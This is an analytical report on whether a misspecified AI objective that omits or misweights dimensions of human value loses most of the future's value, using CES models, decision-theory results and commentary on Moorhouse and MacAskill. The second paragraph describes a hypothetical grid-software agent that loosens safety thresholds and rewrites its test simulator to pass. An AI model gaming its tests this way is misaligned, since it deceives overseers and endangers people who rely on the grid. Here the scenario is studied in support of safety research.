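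Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a much stronger claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under certain conditions, an objective that scores outcomes is safe for a very capable agent only if it contains a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. The objective has to cover a very large number of alternatives, because any one safe outcome it identifies may turn out to be unattainable. The main theorem assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another, which excludes the kind of learning that Grace relies on. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not from one group to another. Anyone who expects a system that has learned human values to apply them to unfamiliar futures will reject both assumptions.

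Marklund and colleagues' proposal to limit the agent's capabilities is easier to accept. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. It could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrite the simulator so that it still passes the tests. An agent that couldn't alter the simulator would have to pass the original tests. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information about our preferences can improve on uninformed behaviour, if the agent optimises it gently enough and stays close to its default behaviour. The theorem shows that a suitable objective and level of optimisation exist, but it doesn't give designers a way to find them.

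## How much is lost when the dimensions of value are complements?

The 2ε bound holds for every form value could take, but it doesn't give the size of ε when an agent omits novelty or gives it slightly too little weight. We can compare the loss from the same mistake under several forms of value by using a standard economic formula for combining goods, in which a single number controls how easily each good replaces the others.

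### A model with one adjustable number

An agent has a fixed budget of resources, which we can call 1, and divides it among n dimensions of value. It spends x₁ on the first, x₂ on the second and so on, and a unit of resources buys the same amount of any dimension. The true value of the result is

U = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + … + wₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1 and reflect how much each dimension matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, can be anything from zero to infinity. It stays the same however much of each dimension there is, so economists call this formula the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. To see what σ measures, suppose that the resources needed per unit of novelty rise by 1%, while those needed per unit of happiness stay the same. The best response is to reduce the ratio of novelty to happiness by about 2% if σ is 2, but by only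 about 0.5% if σ is 0.5, because happiness is then a poor replacement for the lost novelty.

When σ is infinite, the formula becomes a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the dimensions are perfect substitutes.

The formula is undefined when σ is 1, because ρ is then 0. As σ gets closer to 1, the formula approaches a weighted geometric mean, x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ and so on, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. With two equally weighted dimensions, happiness and novelty, this is the square root of their product.

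When σ is 0, the dimensions are perfect complements, and value depends only on the scarcest one. Economists call this the Leontief function, and they usually give each good a required proportion, so that value is the smallest of x₁/w₁, x₂/w₂ and so on. For example, a bicycle needs two wheels for every frame, so a third wheel adds nothing.

Between these extremes, complementarity varies in degree. At any finite σ, having more of one dimension makes an extra unit of the others worth more, but the effect is weak when σ is 10 and very strong when σ is 0.1.

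The agent in this model optimises perfectly and knows exactly what its budget can buy, so any loss comes from its objective. The percentages for the model are this report's own calculations, not published findings.

### Leaving a dimension out

Suppose all n dimensions have equal weights, which we can drop because they only multiply the total by a constant. An agent with the right objective spends 1/n on each dimension. Each term is then (1/n)^ρ, the n terms add up to n^(1−ρ), and the value is n^((1−ρ)/ρ), which simplifies to n^(1/(σ−1)).

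An agent that has forgotten one dimension spends its budget equally on the other n − 1. If σ is above 1, the missing term is simply zero, and by the same steps the value is (n − 1)^(1/(σ−1)). Dividing the second value by the first gives the share of the best value that survives:

(1 − 1/n)^(1/(σ−1)).

With ten dimensions, the agent keeps 90% of the best value when σ is 2, 81% when σ is 1.5, 35% when σ is 1.1 and less than 0.003% when σ is 1.01. If σ is 1 or less, it keeps none. When σ is 1, value is a product, and the dimension that gets no resources makes one of the factors zero. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so that dimension adds an infinite term to the sum, and raising the sum to a negative power gives a value of zero.

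At the other extreme, where σ is infinite, the dimensions are perfect substitutes. If all ten have equal weight, an agent that has forgotten one loses nothing, because it can spend the same resources just as well on the rest. If the weights differ, the agent loses value only when the forgotten dimension was the best one to spend on, and the loss is the difference in value between spending on the best and spending on the second best.

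The number of dimensions also matters, but only when σ is above 1. At σ = 2, forgetting one dimension out of two loses half of all value, while forgetting one out of a hundred loses 1%. So people who think a good future consists of a few big things should worry more about omissions than people who think it consists of many small ones.

It is hard to see how anyone could measure σ for human values, but people's judgments about imagined futures limit what it could be. If there are ten equal dimensions and a future without novelty is worth almost nothing, as Yudkowsky claims, σ must be below about 1.1. But he also allows that some single losses would not be fatal, and with ten equal dimensions, a single σ makes the loss of any one of them equally bad. Economists handle such cases by nesting one formula inside another. Value could be consciousness multiplied by a combination of nine other dimensions,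 with σ = 2 among the nine. Losing humour, one of the nine, would then reduce value by 11%, while losing consciousness would reduce it to zero.

### How low does the forgotten dimension fall?

The total losses in the model depend on the forgotten dimension getting exactly nothing. It might instead get 1% of what it should, perhaps because a little of it is useful for something else. With ten equal dimensions, the agent would then keep 69% of the best value under Cobb–Douglas, 9% when σ is 0.5 and only 1% under perfect complements. Under Cobb–Douglas, a future with no novelty is worthless, but if novelty gets even one billionth of the whole budget, 17% of the best value survives.

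In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't go. They prove that if the robot's changes to the world ever settle down, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, so its changes would not yet have settled.

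Our model puts the floor at zero. That seems natural for novelty, since a civilisation can't have less than none, but less natural for happiness, because misery is worse than no happiness. An agent that ignored happiness and misery might cause a lot of misery if that was useful.

When the floor is low enough, additive value gives no protection against omissions. Suppose that two things matter, wealth and clean air, that x and y are the changes in each from today's level, and that value is

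(1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−y)).

This is a sum of two separate contributions, and extra wealth adds less and less. An agent that ignores clean air can use up one unit of it to produce one unit of wealth. Today's total is 0, which is also the highest available. After the agent converts one unit, wealth contributes 0.63 and air contributes −1.72, for a total of about −1.09. After five units the total is about −146, and after ten it is below −22,000. Wealth can never contribute more than 1, but the damage from dirty air keeps growing as long as any clean air is left to use up.

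This example satisfies the conditions of a general result that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove. Loosely, if pushing the world far enough in any direction always makes it either impossible or bad, then optimizing an objective that omits even one attribute eventually makes things arbitrarily bad, provided that the omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds however carefully the included attributes are weighted. They also show that additive value can meet the first condition, for instance when each attribute adds less value per unit of resources the more of it there is.

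In a milder example of theirs, the designers of a website that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best arrangement sets each at 5, for a total of 20. A system that cares only about revenue and engagement would raise both to about 7.07 and let the other two fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. So omitting half of the dimensions loses 29% of the best possible value in this example. But the designers may well have done better without optimisation, because they started from a simple ranking with plenty of diversity and well-being.

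Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the robot can leave the unmentioned attributes exactly as they are. Any increase in the robot's objective is then a real gain, as long as that objective correctly describes the value of the mentioned attributes with the others held fixed. In the clean air example, the robot would have to produce wealth without affecting the air. They admit that this is difficult to do for a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

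### Products of many factors

Some people who worry about the long-run future think of value as the product of its dimensions. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that a future can go well in nearly every way and still lose most of its value through a single flaw. They suggest that a future of happy and free clones might fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. They compare this to personal well-being, where a life that goes very well apart from severe depression may be closer to a typical life than to the best ones.

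They illustrate this with a toy model in which value is the product of several factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others is worth only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% is worth about 0.48.

These numbers are bleak mainly because the factors are so low. A factor drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so a typical future in this model gets several important things badly wrong. If each of the five factors lay between 0.95 and 1, their product could not fall below 0.77. Multiplying the factors also makes every loss look larger than taking their geometric mean would. The model therefore supports the claim that one large flaw can ruin a future whose dimensions are complements, but it doesn't show that flaws will be large. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue for that separately by listing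 issues, such as the treatment of digital minds, on which a civilisation could choose the wrong answer.

### Giving a dimension the wrong weight

Now suppose the agent includes every dimension of value but has the weights slightly wrong. The true weights are 0.45 for happiness and 0.55 for novelty, and the agent swaps them.

If happiness and novelty are perfect substitutes, the agent should spend everything on novelty, for a value of 0.55. It spends everything on happiness instead and gets 0.45, a loss of 18%.

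Under Cobb–Douglas, the best plan gives each dimension a share of the budget equal to its weight. The agent gives 55% to happiness and 45% to novelty when the best split is the reverse, and it loses only 2% of the achievable value.

If happiness and novelty are perfect complements and the weights are the proportions in which they are required, the agent has more happiness than it can use and only 0.45/0.55 of the novelty it needs. Value falls to 82% of its maximum, again a loss of 18%.

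The least damaging error is the middle one, where the dimensions are imperfect complements. To state the Cobb–Douglas result in general form, let the true weights be a₁ to aₙ and the agent's weights b₁ to bₙ.

1. To get the most value from a budget of 1, an agent must make the last bit of spending equally useful in every dimension. Under Cobb–Douglas this means that aᵢ/xᵢ is the same for every dimension, so the best spending is xᵢ = aᵢ.
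2. By the same reasoning, the mistaken agent spends xᵢ = bᵢ.
3. The share of the best value that it achieves is therefore the product of the terms (bᵢ/aᵢ)^aᵢ.
4. The logarithm of that product is minus the sum of the terms aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ), and this sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of b from a.

The proportion lost is therefore 1 − exp(−KL). Statisticians use the KL divergence to measure how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and here it does the same for sets of weights. In the example it is 0.0201, which gives the loss of 2%.

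This formula covers both misweighting and omission. When the weights are nearly right, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error, like the loss in Wentworth's model. An agent that weights happiness and novelty equally is half as far off, and it loses 0.5%. But if an agent gives no weight to a dimension that matters, the divergence is infinite and the loss is total.

In between, the loss grows slowly. With ten equal dimensions, an agent that gives one of them half its correct weight loses about 2%. An agent that gives it a tenth of its correct weight loses 13%. On these assumptions, MIRI's alien species, whose boredom is set much lower than ours, would create a future worth most of what we could have created. A reader who finds that future nearly worthless must think that novelty is a stronger complement than Cobb–Douglas allows, or that it has far more than a tenth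 of the total weight.

Halving the error halves the loss, to 9%, when the dimensions are perfect complements. When they are perfect substitutes, the loss depends only on which dimension the agent ranks first, so the agent loses the full 18% if it gives happiness a weight of 0.501 and nothing if the weight is 0.499.

The weights mean different things at the two extremes, which complicates the comparison. For perfect substitutes, a weight is the value of one unit of the dimension, while for perfect complements it is the share of the budget the dimension should get. We can use either meaning throughout. The formula at the start of the section uses the first. To use the second, we replace each weight w with w^(1/σ), which makes the best share of the budget equal to the weight at every σ. The table gives the proportion of the best possible value that the agent loses under each meaning.

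| How the dimensions combine | One of ten equal dimensions omitted | 0.45 and 0.55 swapped, as worth per unit | 0.45 and 0.55 swapped, as ideal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (σ infinite) | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| σ = 2 | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| σ = 0.5 | 100% | 1% | 4% |
| Perfect complements (σ = 0) | 100% | 0% | 18% |
| All or nothing, no resources to spare | 100% | does not apply | 100% |

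Complementarity reduces the value lost when the agent is wrong about what a unit of each dimension is worth, because it pushes the agent towards a balanced mix whatever its weights are. With perfect complements, the mix is exactly equal. But if the agent is wrong about the ideal mix itself, complementarity increases the loss, because a surplus of one dimension can't make up for a lack of another.

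So strong complementarity makes omitting a dimension disastrous, but it need not make misweighting any worse. Even in the worst of the CES cases, swapping weights of 0.45 and 0.55 leaves 82% of the best value. In this model, a defender of the tolerance argument who expects only misweighting can therefore accept that the dimensions of value are complements.

### All or nothing

In the last row of the table, which is not a CES function, value is zero unless every dimension reaches a threshold. This form fits Yudkowsky's phone number analogy.

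Suppose that happiness needs 45% of the budget and novelty needs 55%. An agent that thinks the right figures are 46% and 54% gives novelty one percentage point too little, and the future is worth nothing. Although the two objectives are almost the same on paper, the agent's objective assigns this future the full value of a perfect one, while the true objective assigns it zero. The uniform error is therefore as large as it could be, and the 2ε bound puts no useful limit on the loss.

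An agent in this situation can tolerate a small error if there is slack. If happiness needed only 40% of the budget and novelty 50%, a tenth would be left over, and a split of 46% and 54% would pass both thresholds. Swapping the original weights would still fail, because novelty would get only 45%. Whether a small error causes failure therefore depends on whether it is smaller than the slack, and an agent that uses every spare resource for something else won't leave any slack unless its objective requires it to.

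A whole civilisation probably has less abrupt thresholds than a phone number. Suppose that each person's life is worthless to them below some threshold of novelty, and that these thresholds are spread evenly between 50% and 60% of some standard. Reducing everyone's novelty from 60% to 59% would then ruin a tenth of the lives. That is a terrible result for a small error, but it isn't the loss of everything. A tiny error would destroy all value only if the threshold applied to the whole future at once.

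### What psychologists found about wrong weights

Psychologists have studied a version of the misweighting problem by asking how much it matters if a prediction uses the wrong weights. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reviewed studies that used a weighted sum of a few scores to predict outcomes such as diagnoses or grades. In one study, researchers predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. With the best possible weights, the predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual grades. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60, and random weights with the correct signs gave an average of 0.51. People who made the predictions by judgement averaged 0.33.

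Dawes explained this by what decision researchers call a flat maximum, which means that small changes to the best weights hardly change the output. His example is that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated. If the weights are instead 0.45 and 0.55 in one formula and swapped in the other, the correlation is 0.98. Other researchers saw this insensitivity as a problem because it makes it hard to tell from the data which of several models is right. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argued that it is useful because it lets people choose the model that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

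This result holds only under certain conditions, which limits the support it seems to give the tolerance argument. Somebody must have picked the right variables and put them on a common scale. Higher scores on each variable must go with better outcomes whatever the other scores are, and the variables must not be negatively correlated. Dawes stressed the first condition. He thought experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at adding it up, so they should choose the variables and leave the adding to a formula. In our terms, his results are reassuring about misweighting once somebody has ruled out omissions.

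The condition about correlations fails when an agent has to divide a budget. In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (1978), a report from the year before Dawes's article, the psychologist Gary McClelland replied to an earlier version of the case for equal weights. He accepted the results about prediction but pointed out that a decision is a different task. Somebody predicting grades wants to be roughly right about every student, while somebody making a decision wants the single best option and can ignore any option that another one beats in every respect. Among the remaining options, more of one good thing always means less of another, so the attributes are negatively correlated even if they are positively correlated in the population as a whole.

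McClelland's main example has two attributes whose squares add up to 1, so the available options form a quarter of a circle. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the best option is worth 0.79. Equal weights select an option worth 0.71, a loss of about 10%. Swapping the weights loses 40%. The choice is the same as in our model at σ = 2, but value is measured on a different scale. On McClelland's scale, swapping weights of 0.45 and 0.55 would lose about 2%. Value is still flat near the maximum, so small errors in the weights lose little, but large enough errors lose much more.

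The loss also depends on how sharply the attributes trade off against each other. McClelland found that equal weights never lose more than about 8% when a decision-maker can have nearly the maximum of both attributes, but can lose almost half when each gain in one requires giving up nearly as much of the other. In the second case, ranking the attributes correctly is essential, as it is for an agent that faces perfect substitutes.

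Dawes and McClelland both used the same real case. In the 1970s, researchers helped the Denver police department choose a new bullet by rating the candidates on their power to stop an attacker and the injuries they would cause. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted the two considerations equally, and Dawes reports that everyone accepted the resulting choice. McClelland looked at the same ratings and found that only three of the 80 bullets could be the best choice under any weights. If stopping power deserved a weight of 0.7, using equal weights would mean choosing a bullet with only 65% of the value of the best one. Dawes was right that people could live with the choice, but their acceptance doesn't show how close it was to the best by anyone's actual values.

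McClelland still concluded that getting the order of importance right is usually enough. When the true weight is 0.25 in the circular example, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the value. He also described a system that an automobile club used to score 24 cars on 11 attributes. With equal weights, the top-ranked car was one that scored 59 on the club's own weights, compared with 68 for the best car. With weights based only on the order of importance, the best car ranked first.

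### The right weights in the wrong formula

Nearly all of this research assumes that value is a weighted sum. Dawes describes one exception, an experiment in which the experimenters gave each of a set of ellipses a value that depended on its size, shape and shade of grey. They multiplied these features in pairs and added the three products, so the features were complements. An equally weighted sum of the three features, which ignores the complementarity, still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values.

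An agent that optimises that sum may still produce no value. Suppose it has a budget of 1 to divide among the three features, and value is again the sum of the three products. The best plan spends a third on each, for a value of 1/3. But every way of dividing the budget gives the same sum, so the agent has no reason to prefer the best plan to one that spends everything on size, which makes all three products zero. The sum tracked value very well in the experiment because few, if any, of the ellipses combined an extreme amount of one feature with nothing of the others.

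An agent can therefore have the right weights and still do great harm if it is wrong about how the dimensions combine. Suppose the true value function is Cobb–Douglas, with weights of 0.45 on happiness and 0.55 on novelty, and the agent knows the weights but overestimates σ. If it thinks σ is 2, it loses only 0.5% of the achievable value. If it thinks σ is 10, it spends 88% of its budget on novelty and loses 29%. If it thinks the two are perfect substitutes, it spends nothing on happiness and loses everything, as it would if its values omitted happiness entirely.

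## Does the size of the loss depend on how value is measured?

The comparison of complements and substitutes gave each loss as a percentage of the best possible value, and that percentage depends on the scale used to measure value. If we raised every value in the comparison to the hundredth power, the ranking of futures would stay the same, and an agent with the right objective would still choose the same one. But a future worth 98% of the best on the original scale would be worth only 13% on the new one. Since the same mistake can be slight or disastrous depending on the scale, the tolerance argument needs a reason to prefer one scale over the other.

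The choice of scale also affects what we should call the assumption that critics suspect the argument makes. "Separability" is the obvious name but an imperfect one, because in economics it describes how somebody ranks outcomes, and a ranking doesn't include percentages.

### Turning a product into a sum

Consider again a future whose worth is its happiness multiplied by its novelty. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

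log(happiness × novelty) = log(happiness) + log(novelty).

When the amounts of happiness and novelty are both above zero, the sum of their logarithms ranks futures exactly as their product does, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. Multiplicative value is therefore additively separable, even though happiness and novelty are complements.

The economist Gerard Debreu worked out which rankings have this property in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (2013), first published in 1960. His theorem covers rankings that order any two outcomes, contain no cycles and are continuous, meaning roughly that a better outcome stays better after a small enough change. If at least three dimensions matter, we can test such a ranking by picking some of them, holding the others fixed, and seeing how it orders different amounts of the ones we picked. If that order never depends on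 the levels of the others, whichever dimensions we pick, then some sum of separate contributions represents the ranking. A ranking fails the test if, for instance, people would trade some happiness for novelty when they are free but not when they are prisoners.

With only two dimensions this test is too weak, and the ranking has to pass another. It is named after G. Thomsen, whose geometrical result Debreu uses in his proof. Suppose 1 unit of happiness with 4 of novelty is exactly as good as 2 with 2, and 2 with 6 is exactly as good as 3 with 4. Then 1 with 6 must be exactly as good as 3 with 2. A ranking that multiplies happiness by novelty passes, since both products are 4 in the first comparison, 12 in the second, and 6 in the third.

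Under multiplicative value, a future with perfect happiness and no novelty still ranks at the bottom. As novelty falls towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the novelty term can outweigh everything else in the sum.

A ranking can also forgive omissions without being additively separable. Let each dimension run from 0 to 1, and let value be

0.3 × happiness + 0.3 × novelty + 0.3 × freedom + 0.1 × happiness × novelty.

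Here, how much freedom we should give up for a little more happiness depends on how much novelty there is, so no change of scale can turn this value into a sum. Yet losing all novelty reduces value by only 40%, and a 5% shortfall in each of the three dimensions reduces it by about 5.5%. Separability in Debreu's sense is neither sufficient nor necessary for tolerance.

### What makes a loss slight?

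Suppose a ranking puts the best future first, a future with 95% of the right amount of novelty second, and one with no novelty last. The numbers 1, 0.95 and 0 fit this ranking, but so do 1, 0.01 and 0. Economists call a scale ordinal if only the order of the numbers means anything, and cardinal if the sizes of the gaps do too. Caldini (2023) explains in *On the notion of measurable utility* that a cardinal scale needs axioms that let us compare differences in utility as well as rank the alternatives. Anyone who calls a future slightly worse than the best one is comparing differences, because they mean that the gap between the two is small relative to some other gap, such as the one between the best future and extinction.

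Debreu derived cardinal utility from three starting points: choices between gambles, how often an inconsistent person picks one option over another, and independent dimensions. The additive scale we get from independent dimensions need not agree with the scale we get from gambles, even though the contributions to a sum that represents a ranking are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Gambles seem more relevant here, since the practical question is whether to accept an imperfect future or risk something worse in the hope of a better one.

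In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define the value of a future. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. They value any other future by finding the gamble between these two that is exactly as good as getting that future for certain. A future is worth 0.1, for example, if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

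This works if preferences between gambles meet the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The preferences must order all gambles consistently and without jumps, and the preference between two gambles must not change when we mix each with the same third gamble in the same proportion. The scale is then fixed except for its zero and its unit, which are also all that differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can no longer raise values to the hundredth power, because someone who would swap a future for a 98% chance of the best one would not swap it for a 13% chance.

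A loss stated as a percentage still depends on where zero is set. If extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1, a future worth 0.7 has lost 30% of the possible value, but measured from a world worth 0.5, it has lost 60% of the possible improvement. Extinction is itself an imprecise starting point, as one reader pointed out in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, because humanity could die out violently or after a million pleasant years. MacAskill agreed that the essay should at least have specified near-term extinction.

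A more serious worry is that gambles don't separate how good people think a future is from how much they dislike risk. People who hate the idea of risking extinction will accept a mediocre future rather than gamble, so that future gets a high number even if they think it is much worse than the best one.

This matters because the gamble scale makes many imperfect futures look close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, war is over, and nature thrives. They admit that if their view is correct, we should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to many futures that seem wonderful, even if those futures were guaranteed. Few people would take that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the intuition against taking it is probably mistaken, partly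 because of how value might grow with the amount of space a civilisation fills. But someone who trusts the intuition has a reason to think value is tolerant, whether or not its dimensions are complements.

### How strongly do two dimensions interact?

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out what forms a scale based on gambles can take when several things matter. Value is additive if we are always indifferent between gambles that give the same chance of each level of each good, however the goods are combined. For example, suppose one coin toss leads either to a future with full happiness and full novelty or to a future with neither, while another leads either to happiness without novelty or to novelty without happiness. Both tosses give an even chance of full happiness and an even chance of full novelty. Someone who thinks that happiness and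 novelty are worthless without each other will prefer the first toss, because it offers a chance of having both.

Keeney and Raiffa also give a weaker condition, which they call mutual utility independence. It requires only that our preferences between gambles on happiness stay the same wherever we fix novelty, and the other way round. Value then has the form

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of happiness and novelty, each on its own gamble scale from 0 to 1, and the three weights add up to 1. The last term is the interaction. If k₃ is zero, value is additive. If k₃ is positive, the dimensions are complements, and if it is negative, they are substitutes.

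For example, let U = 0.1u₁ + 0.1u₂ + 0.8u₁u₂, where u₁ is happiness and u₂ is novelty, each with a maximum of 1. A future with full happiness and no novelty is worth 0.1, a loss of 90%. If both dimensions fall short by 5%, the future is worth 0.095 + 0.095 + (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.912, a loss of 8.8%.

This value function is also additively separable. If we multiply U by 80 and add 1, the result factorises as (1 + 8u₁)(1 + 8u₂), so

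log(1 + 80U) = log(1 + 8u₁) + log(1 + 8u₂).

This works even when one of the dimensions is zero, unlike the logarithm of a plain product. On the new scale, losing novelty removes exactly half of the total value instead of 90%, and the two shortfalls remove about 2% instead of 8.8%. Both scales rank futures the same way, but a future without novelty is as good as a 10% chance of the best future on the old scale and a 50% chance on the new one. We can't determine which is right by ranking futures against each other.

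We call value "nearly additive" if the interaction term k₃ is close to zero on the gamble scale. The table shows the effect of the interaction when k₁ and k₂ are equal.

| Interaction (k₃) | Loss if one dimension is missing | Loss if both fall short by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (substitutes) | 25% | 2.6% |
| 0 (additive) | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1 (nearly additive) | 55% | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 8.8% |
| 1 (plain product) | 100% | 9.8% |

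Even in the last row, where losing either dimension destroys all value, the interaction makes small shortfalls slightly less than twice as damaging. With two dimensions, complementarity does little to weaken the tolerance argument for someone who expects only shortfalls.

### A hundred small shortfalls

More dimensions can change that. If a future has a hundred dimensions and achieves 99% of each, the average and the geometric mean are both 0.99, but the plain product is 0.37. Ten dimensions can produce a similar loss if each falls further short. In an example from *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, ten factors at 0.9 have a product of 0.35.

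The gap between 0.99 and 0.37 comes from how much value each measure deducts for a shortfall, not from a disagreement about complements. The geometric mean and the product both fall to zero if any dimension is missing, and they rank all futures identically, because the product is the hundredth power of the geometric mean. But if one dimension falls to 99% and the other ninety-nine remain perfect, the geometric mean falls by about 0.01% and the product by 1%. Using the plain product therefore assumes that a 1% shortfall in humour, for example, loses a hundredth of all the value at stake. On the gamble scale, that means we should accept up to a one-in-a-hundred risk of extinction to correct the shortfall, compared with about one in ten thousand under the geometric mean.

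Simple multiplication is right in a well-known case from economics. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It considers products that require many tasks and defines a worker's skill, q, as the share of a product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does one of the tasks. A worker with a q of 0.95 might ruin one product in twenty or might take 5% off the value of every product. If a product needs a hundred tasks and q is 0.99 for each, it will keep 37% of its full value on average. A firm can't substitute several careless workers for one good one.

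Kremer can multiply the q values of different tasks because each q already measures how one task affects the value of the whole product, and the product has a price. Possible futures have no market price, so a philosopher who wants to multiply has to get the equivalent of q from another source, such as judgments about gambles.

If gambles do measure each dimension, and Keeney and Raiffa's weaker condition holds for all of them, their formula is linear in each dimension when the others stay fixed. A 1% shortfall in one dimension, with everything else perfect, therefore causes 1% of the loss that omitting that dimension would cause. For small enough errors these losses roughly add up, so if every dimension falls short by 1%, the total loss is about 1% of the sum of the losses from omitting each dimension separately.

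When value is additive, those separate costs add up to 1, so the total loss is 1%. In a plain product of a hundred dimensions, each costs everything, so they add up to 100. (The loss is then 63% and not 100%, because the errors are no longer small enough simply to add up.)

Yudkowsky's three cases are the loss of novelty, of contact with reality and of consciousness. Suppose that each loss would destroy all value, and that total value is the product of these three dimensions and a sum of everything else that matters. The losses from removing each dimension separately then add up to 4 times the total value, and a 1% shortfall in everything reduces value by about 4%. For 1% shortfalls to be catastrophic, there would have to be dozens of dimensions that we can't do without.

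### Is the future a product of many factors?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model values a future as the plain product of N factors, each drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays, notes that the average future is therefore worth 2 to the power of −N.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 to show how misleading an average can be. The factors average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Nearly all the loss comes from the factor of 0.03, which is close to an omission. The product of the other five is 0.71, so the small shortfalls alone would have left most of the value intact.

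The model's pessimistic result depends heavily on the scale used to measure value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. With five factors, the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, has a value of 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures are mostly great. (They give 0.48 for the best feasible future, but that is the value at the 99.9th percentile.) Taking the geometric mean of the factors instead of their product keeps the futures in the same order, but raises the share that are mostly great to about 35% and the average value from 0.03 to 0.40.

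Moorhouse and MacAskill argue for measuring the worth of a whole future by gambles, but they don't argue that gambles would produce the numbers in this model. Keeney and Raiffa's work suggests how the multiplication could be defended, since their formula becomes a plain product if their weaker condition holds and losing any one factor is as bad as losing all of them. But the numbers for the factors must then come from gambles too. Saying that a factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 is then a claim about how great a risk of extinction would be worth taking to avoid its likely flaws. Moorhouse and MacAskill give no evidence for that claim, though it would be unfair to expect much from what they call a toy model.

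They also compare the model to personal wealth. Wealth is distributed roughly as we would expect if it were the product of many factors, and people who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. Wealth can at least be measured in money. But a person with a hundredth of somebody else's money is not usually a hundredth as well off, so a loss that is enormous in dollars may be moderate in well-being.

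The size of the loss also depends on the assumption that the factors are independent. Moorhouse pointed out in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that making the factors more correlated can greatly increase the average value of the future without raising the average of any single factor. For example, if all five factors were always equal, the average future would be worth 0.17 instead of 0.03. Some correlation seems likely, because a civilisation wise enough to get one thing right may well get others right for the same reason.

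*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a review of the whole series, objects that no future in the model can be worse than nothing. It mentions futures in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe or gives digital minds no moral consideration. The model does have this gap, and allowing negative factors would not fill it, because the product of two negative factors is positive, so a future with two kinds of horror would count as good. Harms seem to need separate terms that we subtract, and these could make an omission worse than the loss of everything good.

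The same review notes that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have something like 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Improving the future could then matter far more than making sure humanity survives. But the researcher Carl Shulman argued in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that if value is that fragile, people will still get many factors wrong whatever we do. Raising the value of the future from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the maximum is a tenfold improvement that still leaves almost everything lost. He thought we could do more good in worlds where things tend to go right, by preventing a disaster that would stop that from happening. MacAskill replied that this holds for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five, and that people might act when a society already has all but one factor right.

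With so many factors, the size of the loss also depends on what we mean by the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of the best feasible future, the one at the 99.99th percentile, at 1. Another commenter asked whether most of the value might lie in the 0.01% of futures above that point. In a model with a hundred independent factors it does, since those futures hold more than 99% of the expected value. The average future is worth about 10⁻³⁰ of a perfect one, but the 99.99th-percentile future is worth only about 10⁻²⁹. The average future is therefore worth about a tenth of the best feasible one.

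A small fraction of an enormous value may also be large. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still contain real joy and freedom, possibly far more than people have enjoyed so far. The same point applies to Yudkowsky's claim that a future with slightly wrong values would contain almost nothing of worth. Even if the toy model were right, it would show only that such a future has almost none of the value it could have had.

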